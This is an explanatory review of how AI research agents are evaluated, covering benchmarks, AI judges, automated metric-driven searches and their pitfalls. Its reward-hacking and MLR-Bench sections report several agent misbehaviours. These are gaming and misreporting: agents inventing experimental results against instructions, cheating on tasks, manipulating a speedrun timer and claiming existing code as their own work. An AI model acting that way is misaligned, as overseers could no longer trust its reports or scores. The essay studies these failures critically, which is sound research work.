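Agents went from scoring 21% on CORE-Bench to nearly solving it in less than two years. Most developers would replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept using it for *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Among other things, they found that of the 45 tasks at the hardest level, 15 had errors, such as a wrong reference answer, and 20 had shortcuts that let an agent read the answer from a file left over from an earlier run without executing the code. Most of these faults had gone unnoticed because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into the errors or exploit the shortcuts.

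Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. The best agent scored 100% on the new version, and the next four each scored 97.4%. Two agents also scored 100% on a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. The shortcuts had made the old scores less trustworthy, but agents could indeed rerun research code.

The scaffold had a large effect on scores, which a list of top scores doesn't show. Claude Opus 4.6 got its 100% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold from 2024, where GPT-5.4 scored 51.3%. In OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% at the same reasoning setting. Part of the reason was how agents reacted when code broke. They succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause and fixed it, but 68% of the time when they gave up on the original code and wrote their own. The difference was just as large among tasks on which agents had tried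 both, so the difficulty of the papers alone doesn't explain it. GPT-5.4 often gave up on the original code in CORE-Agent.

Agents' stated confidence was also unreliable. In repeated runs with five OpenAI models, agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Someone who delegates this work to an agent therefore can't use its stated confidence to decide what to check.

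To see whether the agents were useful to people, five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Sessions without an agent lasted 2.1 times as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent needed no help once started, so people's own working time probably fell by more than session length did. But the participants were co-authors who knew when they had an agent, and nobody independently checked that the reproduced results were correct.

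CORE-Bench also doesn't test whether an agent can discover that a published result fails to reproduce, because Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose code they had run successfully. They saw no need for others, since they were testing whether agents can run code rather than whether the papers are right. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a selection bias, and it is a serious one for anyone who wants agents to check the scientific literature.

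### Grading open-ended work with an AI judge

PaperBench's judge can compare the agent's work with a published paper, but the judge in *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has no such paper. The benchmark's 201 topics come from workshops, the smaller specialist meetings held at machine learning conferences. The agent gets a workshop's description and must come up with an idea, turn it into a proposal, run experiments and write a paper. Because experiments are expensive, the team took only ten topics through the later stages.

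Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, grade the work from 1 to 10 for qualities such as clarity, novelty, soundness and significance, and the benchmark reports their average. The criteria are the same for every paper, so what counts as a sound experiment on a given topic is left to the judge models. Ideas from all six tested models scored between 7.7 and 8.1 overall. Ministral-8B, far smaller than the leading models, was only 0.4 points behind the best. Complete papers scored much lower, from 3.8 to 4.7.

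The experiments were the main reason. In eight of its ten tasks, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reported results from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real experiment, which is the source of the often-quoted 80% figure. With only ten tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, and the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. More informative than the percentage is that when its code failed, the agent often made up plausible numbers and carried on, even when its instructions explicitly forbade this.

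Chen and colleagues then compared the judge with ten experienced conference reviewers, two per paper. On all five criteria, AI scores did not differ from human scores significantly more than human scores differed from each other. This is weaker support for the judge than it sounds, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference, and if reviewers disagree a lot with each other, a judge can match their level of agreement without being very good.

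Averaging two judges' scores can also hide a disagreement about which system is better. Chen and colleagues compared their own agent with AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes whole papers and has a built-in AI reviewer. The averages were close, at 3.95 for their agent and 4.25 for AI Scientist-v2. But Gemini gave their agent 2.2 and AI Scientist-v2 5.0, while Claude gave their agent 5.7 and AI Scientist-v2 3.5. Their agent had used Claude for its experiments. Language models can recognise and favour their own writing, according to research cited in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), though one comparison on ten tasks can't show that this happened here.

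### What the judge gets to see

A fluent paper with invented results can read exactly like one with real results. In one case from MLR-Bench, a human reviewer became suspicious because a statistical fit was unrealistically good. If the agent had invented more modest numbers, the text alone would have given the reviewer no reason to doubt them. The AI judge found the same fabrication in the code.

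The AI judge's scores are harder to compare with those of human reviewers because the judge had the code, while the reviewers mainly read the paper. The reviewers gave the work an average of 4.4 for soundness and the judge gave it 3.7, a gap that would be expected if the code helped the judge find more of the problems. An AI judge that reads only the paper doesn't have this advantage.

A judge with access to the files can still miss the problem. PaperBench's judge selects the ten files that seem most relevant to a requirement and ignores the rest. A report may also attach a number from a real experiment to the wrong claim. To catch that, a judge has to read a long report, search many files and decide whether particular statements have support. *Beyond fabrication* points out that most evidence in favour of AI judges comes from an easier task, rating the quality of short texts.

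### How reliable AI judges are

AI judges can do comparatively well on questions where people find it hard to agree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 paid participants with graduate-level training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual participant 68% of the time, more often than two participants agreed with each other, and it matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so GPT-5.5 may have agreed with individual participants only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

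However, AI systems wrote both reports in each pair, and a judge that does well there may fail when a human wrote one of the reports. *LitReview Arena* (2026) tested this with literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an AI judge based on the Chinese model Qwen rated them far below GPT-5.2's drafts, with Elo scores (calculated from head-to-head comparisons) of 310 and 2,490. The judge was moderately good at telling whether a review covered the expected papers, but much worse at telling whether its claims were supported. A judge with this bias could rank AI research above human research because of its prose.

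Judges also differ in how strict they are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found large differences in strictness that the usual agreement statistics don't reveal. A company can also update a model without notice or withdraw it in the middle of a study, so an apparent difference between this year's agents and last year's may reflect a change in the judge. Researchers can guard against this by having the judge regularly mark a fixed set of work, which the study estimates would cost a few hundred dollars.

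AI judges seem better at finding faults than at turning them into a grade. In tests for *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an AI auditor correctly flagged a planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the relevant score as far as its rubric required. In 17 of 23 cases, it also rounded the overall score up just enough to reach "accept". Other AI reviewers have been stricter. When Kirgis and colleagues had two agents send their drafts for AI review, the reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds.

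*The Last Human-Written Paper* recommends that the judge model list the faults and a fixed rule calculate the grade. PaperBench works similarly: its judge only passes or fails small requirements, and fixed weights combine the results into a score. This method is harder to apply to open-ended topics like those in MLR-Bench, because nobody can write the requirements until the agent has chosen what to study.

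## Long automated searches for a better number

The best-known demonstrations of automated AI research don't need a judge, because they measure success by a single number chosen in advance. Benchmarks with a fixed metric are scored the same way, but these searches may run for days or weeks, and their designers usually want to beat the best existing result rather than rank models.

### The loop

Most of these searches follow a simple procedure:

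1. Start with a program that works, and measure its score.
2. Have a language model propose a change to the program.
3. Run the changed program for a fixed time.
4. Score the result.
5. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise undo it.
6. Go back to step 2 until the time or money runs out.

The language model does step 2. People choose the number to improve, the starting program, the parts the model may change and when to stop. In some newer systems, the model also controls the search, deciding which earlier result to build on and what to test before it submits a candidate. A verifier still does the scoring, as *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes.

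These choices vary across four cases. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of that name for improving algorithms. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, built autoresearch, which improves the training of a small language model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem from AI safety. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes entering agents in a public contest.

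| Search | Number to improve | Starting point | What may change | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Any score the user can program | A simple program from the user | That program | A fixed time for each test |
| Autoresearch | How well a small language model predicts text | Karpathy's 630-line training program | Anything in that program | Five minutes per experiment, about two days in all |
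| Weak-to-strong researcher | Share of a performance gap closed | Code for existing methods | The training method | Five days |
| Prime Intellect's agents | Training steps needed to reach a set loss | The contest's public code | The optimiser and related settings | About two weeks |

### AlphaEvolve

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a verifier, called the evaluator. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs instead of a single best one. It prompts Google's Gemini models to modify some of these programs, then scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it adds only correct programs with high scores to the database, but preserves some variety. A search that keeps only its best program can get stuck when every small change makes that program worse, whereas a search with a varied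 database can continue from a different program.

On mathematical problems, the model often writes a program that searches for a solution, rather than writing the solution itself. The evaluator runs the program for a fixed time and scores the best solution it finds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this saves money, because running a program costs much less than calling a language model.

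AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns the multiplication of two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The obvious method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that 49 was still the record for general number systems when AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48. When the new method is applied repeatedly to larger N×N matrices, the number of operations grows as N^2.792, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's. The saving is small, but anyone can check it with algebra, and people had been looking for an improvement for more than 50 years. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google has also used AlphaEvolve's algorithms in critical parts of its own computing infrastructure.

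Choosing which number to improve can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out of the goal only when they saw the results.

### Autoresearch

Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. In it, an agent edits a program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and checks how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. *"The Karpathy Loop"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped.

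With 700 attempts, some of the 20 changes could have looked like improvements by chance. But Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers, and the time it took to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Lucky measurements on the small model would not have cut the larger model's training time by 11%, so at least some of the changes were real improvements.

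Critics objected that companies have automated this kind of search for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because an agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving nine search methods 24 hours each on Karpathy's task. The conventional methods could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's weights).

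The starting program scored about 0.991 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. TPE, an algorithm from 2011, lowered that to 0.9768 by tuning 14 settings. Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the training code, reached 0.9770. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs of either method, so the two effectively tied. When a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, had to choose values for the same 14 settings, it reached only 0.9904, worse than picking values at random. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a conventional algorithm kept track of the search and Opus 4.6 made about 30% of the proposals.

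TPE, an algorithm with no built-in knowledge of language models, therefore found about as much improvement in a day as a leading agent did. This suggests that a good score on the task is weak evidence of research ability. But the result doesn't fully answer Karpathy, because TPE can only try values within ranges that people have set, while an agent can add something new to the program.

### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

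If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without always being able to tell whether their answers are right. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

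The metric, performance gap recovered (PGR), is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels.

In the main experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Wen and colleagues ran nine agents based on Opus 4.6. The agents worked separately but shared code and findings, and they reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. One of the agents' simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.75, trains only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representations of them. A label may fit well because similar examples have the same label, for instance.

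For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. This human baseline is limited because the researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had more time, since two people working around the clock for a week would put in at most 336 hours. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them select whatever happened to do well on that test, and some found ways to cheat. The agents got much further than a short human effort, but the comparison doesn't show how they would do against a research group that spent months on new methods.

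People also gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. But in development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. Wen and colleagues argue that a search guided only by the score will drop an idea after a bad result, whereas an agent that reads the training logs may find that a wrong setting caused the failure, fix it and try again.

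The team tested two of the methods on other data, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method also worked for judging answers to mathematics problems and computer programs. The other worked for mathematics but failed for programs, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for programs. The team also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system, using a method that had scored 0.78. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects it extracted the model's initial judgements poorly, so a better version might work, but nobody has shown that it does.

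A later project had more success with transfer. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had found training methods that reduced failures such as deception and flattery without making the model less capable. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

### Agents that improve their own scaffold

Some systems apply the loop to an agent's own software. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds an archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and keeps agents according to their scores on two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. AIDE2, from the company Weco, improves the tools and instructions of an agent that runs experiments. An outer loop tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps the changes that score better. Both systems improve only the scaffold, meaning the code and instructions around the language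 model. A better scaffold can get better results from the same model, but it doesn't produce a new one. People choose the benchmarks, and Kirgis and colleagues note that parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search process also stay fixed.

### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. In the original version, the fastest time on eight H100 chips wins. Prime Intellect entered its agents in a newer version that counts training steps instead of time. In that version, contestants can change the optimiser (the part of a training program that turns the model's errors into adjustments to its weights) and related settings, but not the model's design or data.

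In May 2026, Prime Intellect let Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex work on this for about two weeks. The two agents did about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips. The best public record was 3,225 steps when they began, according to Prime Intellect's run archive, *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. Human contestants lowered it to 2,990 while the agents worked. Opus 4.7 then reached 2,930 and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, beating the human record by 2% at most.

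The agents could read other contestants' submissions and depended heavily on them. An important part of Opus 4.7's best program was Contra-Muon, an optimiser variant from a human contestant. Opus 4.7 found it only because the team had to restart the agent, which then looked at the public submissions again. In a separate run where the team required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or spent too long on one method. Opus 4.7 kept stopping to wait for instructions, despite being told to carry on, and was idle for about 22 hours in its first run.

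Three months later, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a larger experiment, with 18 models and 153 runs. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't see other people's recent work. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest human submission claimed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human submission. It had reached 3,010 after the first day and kept improving, unlike many agents on shorter benchmarks. This was the best of several runs, and chance matters a lot, since two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours.

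Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, even when a bug in their own code had caused it. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made the score worse individually but improved it together. The simple loop would have missed these pairs because it would have rejected each change on its own. A long search does test these research skills, but Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs and couldn't tell whether the contest or the models were the reason.

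### How deep the improvements go

The code for every speedrun record is public, so researchers can also compare the kinds of ideas that people and agents contribute. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, classified the first 77 records in the original version of the contest. Between May 2024 and March 2026, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

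METR's deepest category, breakthrough, is for original research that others adopt widely. Its example is Muon, an optimiser that a human contestant introduced in the third record. Developers have since used it to train far larger models, including China's Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Shallow changes include adjusting a setting or updating a software library. Shallow and moderate changes produced most of the contest's progress, together making training about 21 times faster. Deeper changes multiplied that speedup by only about 1.5.

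Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. Two of these systems improved kernels, the low-level code that runs on the chip. Another improved how the chips share the work, and the fourth adjusted the learning rate and trained the model on shorter texts first. It also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four records shallow or moderate, and none introduced an original idea.

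Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. About a third of the records since January 2025 introduced an original idea, so four records picked at random would include no original ideas about 20% of the time. METR also doesn't know how much the human partners directed the work or how many attempts failed.

To get better evidence, METR (2026) ran six agents itself, starting from the 78th record and giving each agent up to $10,000 and five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured their programs again. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of these two agents' ideas and particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. But the maintainer called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for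 other models, and rejected some of the other ideas because they worked only for the exact target loss.

Based on interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimates that a 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. At that rate, $10,000 of human labour would produce an improvement of about 4%, well above what either agent achieved. The agents were better value than people only for small budgets, up to about $3,300 for Opus 4.8. This threshold depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. It falls to $120 if a 1% improvement takes $1,000 of labour, and rises to $14,400 if it takes $10,000.

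Agents can therefore find real improvements once someone has chosen the number to improve, and in Prime Intellect's contest they briefly beat the human record. In each of these searches, people had found a number that a computer could check repeatedly with little computation and that many small changes could improve. Muon was much more useful than its time savings in the speedrun showed, because it also worked in far larger models, but the contest's clock couldn't measure that.

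## What a metric score leaves out

Muon shows that a metric can miss most of what a result is worth. A broader objection is that even a very high score on a fixed metric is weak evidence of research judgement. The argument has four steps:

1. A program can score a task only if someone has fixed the metric in advance.
2. Fixing the metric also settles what the question is, what counts as evidence and when the work is done.
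3. Making those decisions well is a large part of research judgement.
4. An agent can therefore get a high score without showing much research judgement.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that hill-climbing, which means improving a number one step at a time, can't lead an agent to a set of hypotheses worth testing, or to the realisation that its approach has failed and it should start again.

### How well the argument holds

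Benchmark designers have to choose a metric, even if they hide it from the agents, as FrontierML does with its final criteria. *Into the Unknown* (2026) goes further and argues that benchmarks for research agents grade against an anchor, such as a reference solution, that exists because a person has already done the work. That is true of replication benchmarks and Kaggle medals, but not of the speedruns or AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. In those, a verifier can score results that nobody has achieved before, so the designers don't need to know the best answer.

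A metric determines the question and the final test, but an agent still has to decide what to try, which results to believe and when to drop an idea. It also has to decide when to stop, because a higher score is always better. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied these decisions in the logs of 119 runs: 91 on PostTrainBench, eight on the NanoGPT speedrun and 20 on Chip-Bench, where agents improve hardware designs. No Chip-Bench run used all its time, and the median run stopped after 19% of it. On every Chip-Bench task, the best run stopped later than the worst.

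The number of steps an agent took had almost no relation to how well it did (a rank correlation of 0.03). The number of new ideas it first tested in the second half of the run was much more closely related (a correlation of 0.53). On Chip-Bench, agents spent 36% of their experiments on the fourth or later try of the same idea, and these produced only 10% of the real gain. The correlation with new ideas doesn't show that making an agent try more of them would help, but it suggests that scores depend partly on how well an agent explores.

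Interviews with AI researchers give some support to the claim that choosing the question is a large part of judgement. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI, and six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important. One said that a project can't recover from an uninteresting topic. But the researchers also described this work as quick compared with programming and debugging.

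Researchers also need a lot of judgement after the metric is fixed. METR interviewed two contestants who together hold 25 of the NanoGPT speedrun's records, and one of them said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one explored for about 20 hours before finding the idea behind a single record.

A high score is stronger evidence of judgement when an agent couldn't easily get the same score without it. On Karpathy's autoresearch task, a search algorithm from 2011 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, so a good score there is hardly any evidence of judgement. Long speedrun attempts are better evidence, because the stronger models tested their ideas more carefully than the weaker ones. Even then, readers can't tell from the score which decisions were good. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) makes this point about failed runs, which can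 go wrong at any of many choices, and it applies to successful runs too. A high score in a long search is some evidence that an agent can choose and test ideas within a set question, but almost none that it could have chosen the question.

### Reward hacking

The score may be wrong even as a measure of the narrow task. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for reward hacking, argues that tasks with a single metric and many possible actions give an agent ideal conditions to cheat.

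In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

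| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may underestimate a model that might have solved some of the tasks honestly. When METR discarded the cheating attempts instead, it had no data on several of the most informative long tasks. It considers none of the three figures robust.

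METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. METR believes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect the cheating rate, so the rate may not be a fixed property of the model.

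How much agents cheat also depends on the opportunities a task gives them and on the model. PostTrainBench's auditors, who checked most of the runs that Shi and colleagues studied, found that agents had broken the rules in 8 of 14 runs on function calling and none of 15 on competition mathematics. On the tasks where any agent cheated, Shi and colleagues counted 1.6 instances of cheating per run for GLM-5.2 and 0.1 for GPT-5.5. A comparison of these two models on function calling would therefore depend heavily on how much of the cheating the auditors caught.

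#### The CIFAR-10 speedrun

Another test in 2026 shows how much work it can take to separate real progress from gaming. It used the CIFAR-10 speedrun, a contest to find the fastest way to train a network on one Nvidia A100 chip to label small pictures with 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts to beat the record of 1.98 seconds, without internet access.

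Only Fable 5 succeeded. The scoring program reported an improvement of 22.0%, but some of Fable 5's changes affected what the timer measured instead of how fast the network trained. The researchers removed those changes by hand and timed the rest 200 times. The best solution now took 1.83 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%.

The 7.6% was a real advance. Fable 5 started the network on shrunken images, which are quicker to process, and moved to full size later. People already did this in contests with larger images, but nobody had published it for this contest. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered the idea but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 misidentified an existing solution as already using it.

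When these two models failed to improve on the record, the researchers let them start from an older, slower program. The models improved it by 22.9% and 23.4%, mostly by shortening a training schedule that the researchers had padded. From the raw percentages alone, a reader would have concluded that all three models were about equally good.

Fable 5's own reports were not reliable either. It tended to reserve the word "genuine" for its real speedups, which suggests that it could distinguish them from gaming. But after one run, it described features of the starting program as its own work. Much of the gaming began just after Fable 5 declared its work finished and the scaffold prompted it to continue. Scaffolds that keep an agent working can raise its score, as the MLE-bench results showed, but some of the extra points may come from gaming.

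It isn't always clear whether a change is a hack or a poor idea. METR considers the NanoGPT changes that depended on the exact target loss a mild form of reward hacking, but the contest's maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable. Excluding the changes the maintainer would have rejected lowers Opus 4.8's speedup from about 1.5% to 0.9% and GPT-5.5's from about 1% to 0.5%.

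### The best of many runs

A score can be too high even if the agent didn't cheat, because results vary by chance and people tend to report the best one. The size of this effect is easy to calculate.

Take a method that makes no difference at all, and run it 20 times. Each score is the true mean μ plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that one run scores less than z standard deviations above the mean is Φ(z), the area under the bell curve to the left of z. The chance that all 20 runs do so is Φ(z)^20. The expected value of the best run follows from this:

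expected best = μ + σ ∫ z · 20 φ(z) Φ(z)^19 dz ≈ μ + 1.87σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and the integral runs over all values of z. As a rough check, the best run has an even chance of beating the point where Φ(z)^20 = 0.5, which gives Φ(z) = 0.966 and z = 1.82. The average is slightly higher than this because the best run is occasionally very lucky.

If the baseline is 70% accurate and the standard deviation between runs is one percentage point, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will score about 71.9%. A significance test offers little protection if someone applies it only to the best run. With a 5% false-positive rate per run, the chance that at least one of the 20 runs passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

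Most of the exaggeration in a best-run score comes from the first few runs. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) puts it at 1.03 standard deviations for the best of four runs and 1.77 for the best of 16. Picking the best run is fine as long as the reported score comes from a new measurement.

The problem gets worse in a loop that keeps whatever scores better, because each round is another opportunity to keep a change that scored well by luck. Hu and Tang studied loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. With 16 test questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than the models' accuracy on new questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This roughly matches theory. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so 16 times as many questions should make it a quarter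 as large. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 new questions removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

Research agents often mistake this kind of noise for improvement. In the speedrun logs that Shi and colleagues studied, only 16% of the results that agents took for improvements beat the best so far, because repeating the same experiment usually changed the loss by more than the agents' ideas did. 60% of the agents' follow-up experiments built on improvements that weren't real. On Chip-Bench, 29% of the claimed improvements were real, about the same as the 31% among experiments that the agents gave no verdict on.

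Repeating experiments fixes this when they are cheap. Whenever an agent claimed progress, METR reran its solution at least 40 times. The reruns showed that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing. This much repetition was practical because each NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes. A company testing whether a new method helps its largest model may have to spend millions of dollars on a single measurement.

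### Contamination

An agent can also get a high score by remembering the answer. METR saw this when it first started agents from the speedrun's twelfth record, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could name later records when asked, and Opus 4.7 wrote during its run that it would apply known speedrun improvements. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to those in three later records without saying where they came from, so METR couldn't tell whether it had remembered them or worked them out itself.

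METR left these runs out of its results and started again from record 78. In the new runs, none of the models showed any knowledge of later records. By record 78, however, the program already included improvements that AI systems had found, which left less for the next agent to find. METR also couldn't rule out that developers had trained their models on the contest itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they do this.

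Memorisation can also distort comparisons between models. In the CIFAR-10 test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised all of an earlier record program, while Fable 5 had memorised the current one, which was more than a fifth faster. If all three had started from a simple program, Fable 5 could have won by a wide margin just by reproducing the program it had memorised.

Sometimes an agent can find the answer during the test. The AI company Poolside evaluated two of its models on four agent benchmarks for its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) and found all four vulnerable to some degree, because an agent could find solutions in the history of the supplied code or on the web. Poolside removed the leaked history and found no significant cheating in its own runs, but results on public leaderboards showed evidence of cheating.

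Knowing the field is not contamination, though. Fable 5 presumably learned about training on downsized images from published work on other contests, and a person who made the same connection would deserve credit for it. METR distinguishes between knowledge from a task's public code and knowledge from the wider literature. Starting from the latest record mostly addresses the first kind. The second is harder to exclude, and a test that excluded it would no longer resemble research.

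### Whether narrow skill is enough

One reply is that metric scores are indeed poor evidence of research judgement, but that judgement isn't what limits AI progress. Much of the work at leading AI companies may consist of lowering a training loss, making a model cheaper to run or raising a benchmark score. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that agents can do open-ended research, but they acknowledge that they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on such research.

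Owen's interviews gave this reply some early support. In 2024, Owen showed the eight researchers two engineering tests that were then in development. In one, an agent had to replace part of a language model with a more efficient version, then retrain and evaluate it. In the other, it had to find and fix an error in code that runs on Nvidia chips. Six of the eight expected that systems that could do this work would automate a significant part of AI research, with some estimates at half or more of their own working hours. The other two objected that research depends on harder and more open-ended tasks. One thought automating well-defined experiments would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

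Eight people's guesses about their own time are weak evidence, and the share of time saved is not the same as the speedup. If agents did 60% of a researcher's work instantly, Amdahl's law implies that the researcher would finish at most 2.5 times as fast. Still, agents improved faster than most of the group expected. Only two of the eight predicted that within five years agents would write and run experiments from a plain description, and agents were doing so on PostTrainBench less than two years later.

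It is less clear whether research sped up as the six expected. METR cites two staff surveys in which people put their productivity gain at around two times in one and four times in the other, and urges caution about both. Anthropic has reported that one of its models raised the amount of code its staff added to their projects eightfold, but nobody knows how to convert lines of code into research progress. Five of Owen's researchers had recommended measuring how much AI tools help people, not only testing agents working alone, but METR considers such experiments very hard to run accurately.

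The history of the NanoGPT speedrun also supports the reply. By METR's classification, ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas that contestants adapted from earlier work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas that contestants invented made it only another 1.6 times faster. An agent that knew the literature and tested its ideas diligently could in principle have produced most of the speedup.

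But those borrowed ideas also took research to produce, and they began to run out. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. METR estimates that a 1% speedup from an invented idea takes about eight times as much human effort as one from a borrowed idea.

METR compares narrow skill to picking low-hanging apples to explain why it may have limited effect. An agent that can reach only the low apples picks them quickly and beats a person on a small budget. Running it again doesn't double the harvest because those apples are gone, while a person can move on to the higher branches. By this reasoning, agents produce a quick gain and then level off, and further progress has to come from people or from agents that can find other kinds of improvement.

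Newer agents do seem to get better results. On *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect's leaderboard for its larger experiment, the starting program took 3,290 steps. After 24 hours, Opus 4.8 had cut that to 3,180, Opus 5 to 3,045 and Fable 5 to 3,010. If each new model can find improvements that the last one missed, the levelling-off may matter less than METR's comparison suggests.

The reply therefore supports using metric scores as evidence about one kind of work, which may be a large part of what AI companies do, but not as evidence of research judgement. It also makes the scores' other faults more serious, because a company that let agents optimise its models would have to catch the same gaming and false improvements that METR and the CIFAR-10 researchers removed by hand.

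It would also have to choose metrics that predict what works in its largest models. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest gains in training efficiency came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. An agent that tests its ideas on small models, because only those are practical to train hundreds of times, could discard those innovations.

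## AI-written papers sent to peer review

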